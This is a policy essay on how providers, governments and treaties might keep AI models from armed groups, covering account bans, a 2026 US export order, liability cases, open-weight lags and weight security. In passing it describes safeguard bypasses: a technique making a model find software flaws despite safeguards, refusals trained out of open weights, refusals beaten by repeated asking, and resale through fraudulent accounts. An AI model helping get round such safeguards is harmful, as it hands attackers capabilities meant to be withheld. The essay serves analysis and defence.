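A company that hosts a model can cut off an armed group within minutes once it knows which customers belong to the group. It usually learns this only when the group makes a mistake or someone else supplies a name. Government restrictions face the same difficulty. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep two models from foreigners. The company had no reliable way to tell who was foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

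### What can a provider see?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models for terrorism. These terms let a company close an account without having to prove a crime, but they don't stop anyone from signing up.

In China, government rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that promotes terrorism or extremism. A provider that finds a customer using its service illegally must restrict or end the service, keep the records and report to the authorities. But the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't clearly oblige a Chinese company to monitor a customer in Yemen.

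OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Users can hide their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, that reached ChatGPT this way and used it to write comments on American technology policy. Regional blocks would work no better against armed groups than refusing every cloud customer from Somalia or Yemen, because a supporter abroad could open the account.

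Identity checks are usually light. A person can often open a chatbot account with an email address or a telephone number. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some business customers for a government identity document before giving them API access to its most advanced models. The document identifies the customer but doesn't show whom they work for.

Providers can also examine what customers ask for. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block requests that look dangerous. A classifier can block a request for help with a cyberattack whoever sends it, so it can stop a supporter with a clean record or a group that is on no sanctions list. Classifiers are much less useful against requests that look harmless, such as one to translate a speech.

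Investigators can then look for patterns across many conversations, if the company still has them. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 model, partly to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic used automated safeguards and its investigators' own work to find the 832 accounts in its study of cyber misuse.

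The total number of bans is much larger. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. A blog post, *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, cites the company's figure of 1.45 million for the second half. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or more users. Customers appealed 35,000 bans in the first half and 52,000 in the second, and Anthropic reversed about 3 percent of the appealed bans in each period.

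Anthropic does not say how many of these accounts belonged to terrorists or militants. OpenAI's threat reports describe individual cases, mostly involving states and criminals, and give no total either. No leading Chinese developer is known to publish comparable reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether armed groups rarely use hosted models or are rarely caught, and the companies may not know either.

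### How do banned users get back in?

Banned users can return with false details, a borrowed or stolen account, or the help of a reseller. In the largest documented case, Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, of secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model. The Next Web reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, no more than an ordinary user might send.

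Armed groups are unlikely to run thousands of false accounts, but they could get access through someone else's. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some people who thought they were using Kimi were using Claude, and Anthropic had no direct relationship with any of them. One forwarded request contained working credentials linked to a Russian defence agency.

Legitimate products create a similar gap. Many companies build a model into their own software, and the model's provider may know the software company but not the people who use its product. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company's internal tools and automated agents can send requests to a restricted model even if the people using them never log in to it. A provider can require its business customers to screen their own users, but the provider then depends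 on how well they do so.

### Approved customers only

A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by denying access by default and approving customers one at a time. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for a group of large technology and finance companies, including Amazon, Google and JPMorganChase, and for more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

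In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it merged the programme into a wider scheme with three levels of access, for which security professionals apply.

An armed group would find it far harder to pass as a bank's security department than as one of millions of chatbot users. It would probably have to recruit an employee of an approved organisation or break into that organisation's systems, and each newly approved organisation gives the group another target. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will eventually need such tools for defence, which is too many to examine as closely as the first fifty.

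Another limit is that one company's restrictions can delay an armed group's access only until a less scrupulous competitor catches up. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, for selected partners, had fewer. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

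At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, but not permanent residents. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

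Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers in export-control law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither power is about armed groups, but Lutnick's order applied to their foreign members because it applied to all foreigners.

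Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its less capable models running. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

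The government and the company disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the view of David Sacks, a former White House adviser, that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor flaws. Other models that Anthropic tested on the same task, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, the order did not deny this ability to anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

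The legal basis was weak too, because BIS had long treated cloud services as outside export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who receives only answers never obtains the underlying technology, and that calling this a "release" of the model stretches the term considerably. The government could reply that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers. The essay points out that programmers can likewise reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the court probably had nothing left to block.

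Members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence behind the order and asked whether the department had followed the required consultation process. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that such letters do not need formal approval from other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate voluntarily. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI had already restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June at the government's request.

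### Could a government aim more narrowly?

The United States was able to switch off a hosted model worldwide in a few hours, and China could presumably do the same to a model hosted by a Chinese company. But the American order restricted access by nationality, which was a poor way to single out the people it was meant to stop. An American citizen who supported ISIL would still have been allowed to use Fable, while a hospital in London would not. In practice, Anthropic cut off everyone, so nationality made no difference. Membership of an armed group is also harder to check than nationality, which is printed in a passport.

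Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no proportionate remedy for a risky model, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. Shutting down a whole model also harms allies. Christakis (2026) denies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, but European customers still lost access, and some may now prefer a provider that Washington cannot shut down.

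Export letters can be much narrower. BIS has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A government that knew a trading firm was a front for an armed group could similarly give the firm's name to every large AI company, and ask each to close the firm's accounts and look for other accounts with the same payment details. American sanctions law would be a safer basis for this than export law because it already covers services.

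Such a warning would depend on intelligence the government was willing to share, and it might be wrong. A company that receives a secret warning has little reason to question it, so the customer would need a way to appeal.

### When is a company liable for serving a listed group?

American sanctions law can penalise a company that did not know whom it was serving. A criminal conviction for material support, however, requires proof that the company knowingly helped a designated foreign terrorist organisation and knew of either the designation or the group's terrorism. Material support includes services and expert advice as well as weapons and money. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that it could include training in peaceful methods, so a company that knowingly served ISIL could not excuse itself by saying that ISIL used its model only to translate.

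Companies are rarely prosecuted for supporting armed groups, but it has happened. The French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 to conspiring to support ISIL and the Al-Nusrah Front, and agreed to pay about $778 million. It had paid the groups so that its Syrian factory could keep operating. Lafarge's executives had negotiated with the groups, which makes the case very different from that of an AI company that fails to notice an armed group's account among millions.

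Victims can also sue anyone who "aids and abets" an act of international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance. The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. After an ISIL gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies knew ISIL used their platforms to recruit and raise money and had not done enough to remove the group.

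The Court ruled unanimously for the companies. They had offered ISIL the same service as everybody else, and the relatives had not connected that service closely enough to the attack. Knowing in general that some users were terrorists did not make the companies liable. The justices did not rule out claims against a company that gave a terrorist group special treatment or sold something unusually dangerous. In 2025 the Court applied similar reasoning when it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers, whose weapons often reached drug cartels through dealers.

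An AI company could rely on *Taamneh* if an armed group used an ordinary account that nobody had noticed, but its position would be worse once its own investigators had identified the group. It might also be worse than Twitter's because Twitter carried messages that ISIL had written, while a model generates the answers itself. During a related case in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law protecting websites from liability for their users' posts might not cover text written by AI.

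Most cases against AI companies so far have concerned harm to users or attacks by individuals. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother continue her suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled. The family of a wounded girl sued OpenAI after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The company had banned the attacker's account the previous year but had not told the police, because it did not think the messages showed an imminent plan. No court appears to have held an AI company liable for serving a listed group.

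If liability depended only on knowledge, a provider would have a reason not to examine its customers' conversations, because it could then truthfully say that it had not known who they were. Sanctions law partly corrects this, since the Treasury can fine a company that did not know, and it usually reduces the penalty for one that had good controls and reported its own mistake. These American rules do not cover a rebel group that the United States has not designated, unless some other sanction applies to it.

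### Chang Guang and the Houthis

Satellite companies have faced the same question for longer than AI companies. In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, of directly supporting Houthi attacks on American interests. American officials told the Financial Times that the company had supplied images that helped the Houthis target warships and merchant vessels in the Red Sea, and that the Chinese government had ignored their private complaints.

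Chang Guang denied doing any business with the Houthis or Iran and called the charge a fabrication. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not familiar with the situation. The United States did not publish the images or the orders for them, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company knew where its images were going, or whether a reseller or Iran passed them on.

China had unusually good means of checking the American account. Chang Guang grew out of a state research institute, and the government of Jilin province owns part of it. A satellite company's records show who ordered each picture, of what place and when, so repeated orders for the same shipping lanes should stand out. China had also voted for the Security Council's embargo on the Houthis, which covers arms and technical assistance related to military activities. It could have examined the orders and reported its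 findings to the Council without accepting the American account, but no such inquiry is publicly known.

A government can quickly cut off a commercial service when it knows which account to block. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that it had bought for Ukraine through an American government system. Ukraine was a friendly state with a known account. An armed group such as the Houthis would be unlikely to order under its own name, so someone would first have to find its account.

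### Starlink in Sudan

Access to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, is harder to refuse because fighters and civilians share the same equipment. Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. Most of the country lost its telephone and internet connections in February 2024, and traders smuggled in Starlink terminals from neighbouring countries. RSF fighters used them to communicate and charged civilians to go online. The army-led government had banned the terminals, which had no licence to operate in Sudan.

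SpaceX told users that it would end Starlink service at the end of April 2024 in countries where it had no licence, including Sudan. Nearly a hundred aid organisations objected. Community kitchens depended on the service to receive donations, and families used it to get money from relatives abroad. Many terminals in Sudan kept working after that date.

SpaceX can locate a Starlink terminal, but the location does not prove who is using it. In October 2025 the company disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, where location was good evidence of who was using them. In Sudan, switching off every terminal in territory held by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) would have disconnected hospitals as well as fighters.

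In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine tried another method, to stop Russian troops from using smuggled terminals. Owners had to register their terminals with the Ukrainian authorities, and SpaceX cut off the unregistered ones in Ukraine. Russian units lost connections they relied on. Sudan could not simply copy this, because the government that would keep the register is one of the two sides in the war and would have a strong reason to leave out civilians living under the RSF. Aid agencies might be able to keep a register of hospitals and kitchens instead, though fighters could still seize a registered terminal.

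The United States licenses SpaceX and could have pressed it to adopt such a scheme. In January 2025 the US government found that the RSF had committed genocide and imposed sanctions on the group's leader, but it did not designate the RSF as a terrorist organisation. It is not known to have issued any public order restricting the group's use of Starlink. An order to switch off Starlink throughout Sudan would have been much easier to write and enforce, but it would have hurt the people who had no other way to receive money for food.

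## What can a pact do about model weights that anyone can download?

A pact could delay armed groups' access to a new AI ability, probably by less than a year, if developers held back the weights of the first models to have it. Once a developer publishes the weights, no agreement can get them back. Chinese companies make nearly all of the best open-weight models, so a pact on publishing would depend mainly on China.

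### Can a developer limit who uses a published model?

Copies of a published model stay online even if the developer withdraws it, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out. A download site could ask for an identity document first, but the check would fail once one person who passed it shared the file.

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away in a few chip-hours. The developer also can't monitor or ban people who run the model themselves, so a group with the weights is limited only by what the developer left out of the model.

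### How far behind are the open models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models with that of closed models. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had found open models six to ten months behind.

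Other measurements give similar results. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, put Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking in October. Epoch AI also found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model released six months earlier.

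These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

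The best open models need a server. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released in November, is built on a model with 750 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 750 gigabytes, so a group would need at least ten H100 chips to hold them, or five if it compressed the weights to 4 bits. Smaller models run on a single gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best of these trailed the leading models by a year or less. The tests behind that finding mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and users' preferences, so the lag may be longer on a project such as missile software.

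Running costs are falling too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The rate varies greatly with the task, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold. In one of Epoch's tests, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. If costs fell 13-fold, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later.

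### How long could denial last?

An armed group that cannot use the closed model has to wait until somebody publishes an equivalent and until it can afford to run it. Roughly:

denial in years = the longer of (L + W) and log(C ÷ B) ÷ log 13

L is the lag between a closed model and the open model that matches it, and W is any further wait because the latest open release just missed the new ability. C is the cost of the task when the ability first appears, and B is the group's budget for it.

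In mid-2026 Chinese developers released a leading open model about once a month, so W was perhaps zero to two months. With a lag of four to seven months, denial would last four to nine months for a group that could afford the task from the start. If the task first cost $10,000 and the group had $1,000, it would wait about eleven months for the price to fall that far. A group limited to one gaming computer might wait a year or more.

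The estimate assumes that developers keep publishing their best models, that nobody steals the closed model, and that no reseller gives the group access to it. It also assumes that the cost of doing dangerous tasks falls as fast as the cost of answering benchmark questions, and that the group has the skill to use the model. A shortage of programmers or laboratory staff could delay the group for much longer.

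The lag may now be growing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI's next flagship, due in November, could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad. One cause is the American rule on overseas data centres. Another is that OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

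The American rule does little to stop an armed group from renting a server, but it may delay the model the group would run there. The length of any delay depends partly on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that 2027 would be critical in determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Z.AI also says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

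A delay of a few months helps most where defenders can use it, as in Anthropic's programme for repairing software flaws. Defenders can't protect people from a new pathogen in the same way, so governments would have to use the time for measures such as screening DNA orders.

### What could states do before publication?

States could leave developers free to publish model weights, as the United States nearly does. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk cover certain closed models and, reportedly, no open ones.

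States could instead require tests and make developers hold back any model above a danger threshold. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers that allow more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe. It also explains why one company's caution achieves little. Anthropic had flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a possible aid to weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so DeepSeek's model may have been less dangerous, but there was no common test to check this.

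A pact could add most by setting a shared threshold, because a handful of companies in two or three countries make the models that would reach it. The states would have to agree on the test as well as the principle. It is harder to determine whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen than to count the operations that went into training it.

Developers can also remove an ability before publishing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some evidence suggests that leaving material out of training lasts longer than teaching a model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the training data for fairly small models. The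 models then withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of such material, far more than it takes to undo refusals, but they could still use dangerous information if a user pasted it into a question. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because a model that can repair code has learned much of what it needs to attack code.

A fourth choice is for the developer to offer the model first on its own servers, where it can see how people misuse it, and publish the weights months later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and said the weights would follow at the end of the month. Z.AI reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model in August. A pact could lengthen these delays, but a developer would lose customers with every extra month if a competitor outside the pact published sooner.

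### The American control on closed weights

The United States has tried a fifth method, export licences. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites, among its reasons, an official assessment that AI could make it easier for states and non-state actors to develop weapons of mass destruction.

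Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations anywhere in the world. National Law Review explains that BIS would normally have approved exports to a group of favoured countries and refused exports to others. Published weights were exempt because American export law doesn't cover published technology, so a company wouldn't have needed a licence to put a model's weights online for anyone to download.

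The exemption made some sense because the strongest models in January 2025 were closed, and a licence could keep their weights from spreading through sales and foreign data centres. But once an open model had an ability, the rule could not have kept that ability from armed groups.

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The control on weights remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it in the same document that restricted overseas data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. The department can still send a company an individual order, as it did to Anthropic in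 June, but that power is of no use once the weights are on the internet.

### China's policy on publishing weights

Chinese leaders have encouraged open release but kept the means to restrict it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and thinks Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Earlier that month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) described meetings where officials discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

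On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold and only four had reached the second. Z.AI's claims for GLM-5.4 suggest that a developer could stay below the second threshold by building a smaller model, so the vaguer third test may matter most.

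According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), a draft from China's commerce ministry would ban outright the export of technology for writing malware that can attack critical infrastructure or government systems. A ministry spokesperson warned of harm to China and to humanity if "non-state actors" or malicious entities obtained such technology. The written outcomes of China's talks with Washington had not included this reason.

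However, the draft does little to stop armed groups from getting access to ordinary models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and does not restrict API access. Publishing a new model could qualify for automatic authorisation. A foreign bank might therefore have to wait for a licence before a Chinese company could install a restricted model on its servers, while an armed group could download a different model published under automatic authorisation.

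Beijing would still gain advance notice. Since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The ministry could later make approval less automatic. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. The controls were still a draft in late November.

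Some developers have become more cautious before the proposal is final. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. But it had kept a top model closed before, apparently for business reasons, so the proposal may not explain the decision.

### Is it worth restricting open models?

Open models let a hospital or a ministry use AI without sending its data to a foreign company. Researchers can study their internal workings, and no provider can withdraw them. Open models also hold down prices, since customers can leave OpenAI or Anthropic for a cheaper model they run themselves. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty China's draft export controls have created for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen. Governments in poorer countries would have good reason to object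 to a pact that left them dependent on American or Chinese servers, especially after Washington's order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points are sound, but Delangue's is stronger where closed models block legitimate security work. In July, Anthropic's new classifier blocked some harmless coding requests.

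The case against open release is that the models' safeguards are weak. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop software exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to trick it somewhat better than other Chinese open models did. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's requests, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

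Safeguards on closed models fail too, but Anthropic could ban the Yemen cell after finding it. If the cell had run GLM-5.2 on its own server, it could have removed the model's refusals and continued.

So far, armed groups don't seem to depend on open models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian insurgent group, was using mostly closed AI to plan attacks. Groups may prefer the most convenient product, and they could switch to open models if closed providers became better at refusing them. Criminal hackers have already used DeepSeek's open model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

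A narrow limit on publishing looks easier to justify than a broad one. If states held back only models that tests showed could help with a pathogen or a major cyberattack, researchers and small companies could keep using all the others. They would lose the strongest models for a time, including some of the most useful for defence. A pact could reduce that loss by guaranteeing foreign hospitals and security teams hosted access, though they would have to trust the guarantee.

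### Stealing weights

A pact that keeps weights unpublished also has to keep them from thieves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Days of work, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Lone professional hacker | Weeks, up to $10,000 |
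| 3 | Crime syndicate, well-resourced terrorist group or insider | Ten experts for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking units in routine operations | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

Most armed groups would be at the first or second level, and a rich one could reach the third. A duty to meet level 3 would therefore protect against direct theft by nearly all of them, but it would not stop a state that stole the weights and passed them on. RAND thought that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies.

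Companies have since improved their defences. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger security with Opus 4, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits work because the files are so large. At one megabit a second, stealing 750 gigabytes would take about ten weeks, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic designed these measures against non-state attackers and said they were not meant to stop state programmes aimed specifically at the company.

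Attackers have also improved. RAND measured them by staff and money, and AI now does some of the staff's work. If $1 million buys what once took $10 million, a crime syndicate may be able to attempt an operation that RAND assigned to a state. States that fixed a security level in a pact would have to revise the defences required for that level every year or so.

### A copy from a sponsor

A state that wants to arm rebels with a model can copy one it already has onto a pocket-sized drive, which can hold 750 gigabytes. It can also send the file over an encrypted connection, so that border checks won't find it. The rebels may need several expensive chips to run a large model, and a server is easier to spot than a file, but the sponsor could give them a smaller model or run the large one for them in its own country.

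If an open equivalent of a general-purpose model appears within nine months, a state that gives the model to rebels it sponsors would give them only a brief advantage. The state would also risk exposing one of its best models, since the rebels could sell their copy or lose it to the enemy.

Specialised models are the greater danger. A defence ministry could take an open-weight model and train it further on its own data about missile guidance or an enemy's air defences. No company would publish an equivalent, so rebels given such a model could keep their advantage for years. The training might need little compute, and many more governments could do it than could build a leading model from scratch. A control that covers only the largest models, as the American one did and the Chinese draft mostly would, could miss these smaller ones. A pact that covers weights would therefore have to forbid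 states from giving armed groups any model adapted for military use, whatever its size.

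## What could a workable undertaking say, and how would a breach be found?

States would most readily accept an undertaking that bans governments from supplying armed groups with computing power, model weights or API access, requires states to act on specific warnings about their companies, and places few restrictions on published weights. Evidence of a breach would usually come from a provider's records or a captured device. Under such an undertaking, a good warning could get a server or an account shut down within days, but states could seldom prove which government had paid for it.

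### Four ways to make the promise

The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Design | Who would join | Whom it would bind | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution like 1540 | Nobody has to | Every UN member, including sponsor states | Months if the permanent members agree, otherwise never |
| US-China undertaking, open to others | Two governments, then any that wish | The countries with most of the leading developers | A year or two for a political text |
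| Guidelines among states that host chips and models | Perhaps twenty or thirty states | Members' companies, through national law | A year or two without China, longer with it |
| Clause in a peace agreement | Two neighbours | The governments most tempted to cheat | As long as the peace talks take |

A Security Council resolution would have the widest reach. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 within a year of George W. Bush's request, and 185 states have reported on how they carry it out, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

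The permanent members cooperate much less today. In March 2026 the committee that oversees the resolution had no chair and only six of its nine experts, and the United States and Russia were arguing over how much freedom the experts should have. The committee must finish a full review by December 2027, which would be a natural time to add AI. China Daily (2026) reports that China's envoy raised the misuse of AI for proliferation at the March meeting. Because the resolution concerns weapons of mass destruction, an addition might cover a model that designs pathogens but would leave out most of what rebels want.

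The United States and China are unlikely to sign anything binding soon. Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that each should reduce the dangers for its own sake, keep the other informed, and treat a binding agreement as a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would not aim for shared norms yet. They point to 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already held that view, so they only had to negotiate the announcement. They could make a similar announcement that they will not give AI to armed groups, since neither would have to stop anything it acknowledges doing.

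Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants much more. He told The Wire China, an online magazine, that the two countries should agree on a non-proliferation regime in which governments review models before release and nobody publishes weights. He would consider loosening American chip controls in return. Sheehan would refuse that trade, because a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

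Mallaby expects every other country to follow, since none has an independent supply of AI technology. That may be true of the leading models, but a state needs only a downloaded model and a server to help rebels it sponsors. Mallaby also reports an objection from Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School that a treaty could hardly define unacceptable uses of AI because civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. A ban on supplying certain groups avoids part of this problem, though governments would have to agree on which groups to ban.

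Guidelines among host states would follow the model of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of four export-control groups of supplier states described by SIPRI. Many likely members already belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and chip supply chains. It began in December 2025 and gained ten more signatories in June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that American allies generally have the power to control at least some advanced chips, so much depends on whether they are willing and able to enforce controls.

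Getting states to agree may be the harder part. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU splits on US-led initiative* that EU countries disagreed about joining Pax Silica, partly because they feared a new export-control regime. China has started the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which some in Washington see as an answer to Pax Silica, according to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. If China doesn't join the guidelines, they won't cover the developers of nearly all the best open-weight models.

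A clause in a peace agreement would be the easiest undertaking to write. Congo and Rwanda have already promised to end "any state support" for armed groups, so a clause on AI would mainly clarify for their oversight committee that servers, accounts and models count as support. But neither country hosts the companies whose records could prove a breach. The clause would work better if the states that do host them promised to answer the committee's requests.

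As of December 2026, no published proposal was known for host-state guidelines on armed groups or for an AI clause in a peace agreement. Both designs extend existing practice.

### An illustrative text

The text below illustrates an undertaking that the United States and China might begin and other host states might join. No government has proposed it. Its definition of an armed group comes from Resolution 1540, its fifth clause develops Kyle Chan's idea of sharing information about dangerous users, and its sixth extends an exception that the Security Council made for aid. The combination and the rest of the wording are new.

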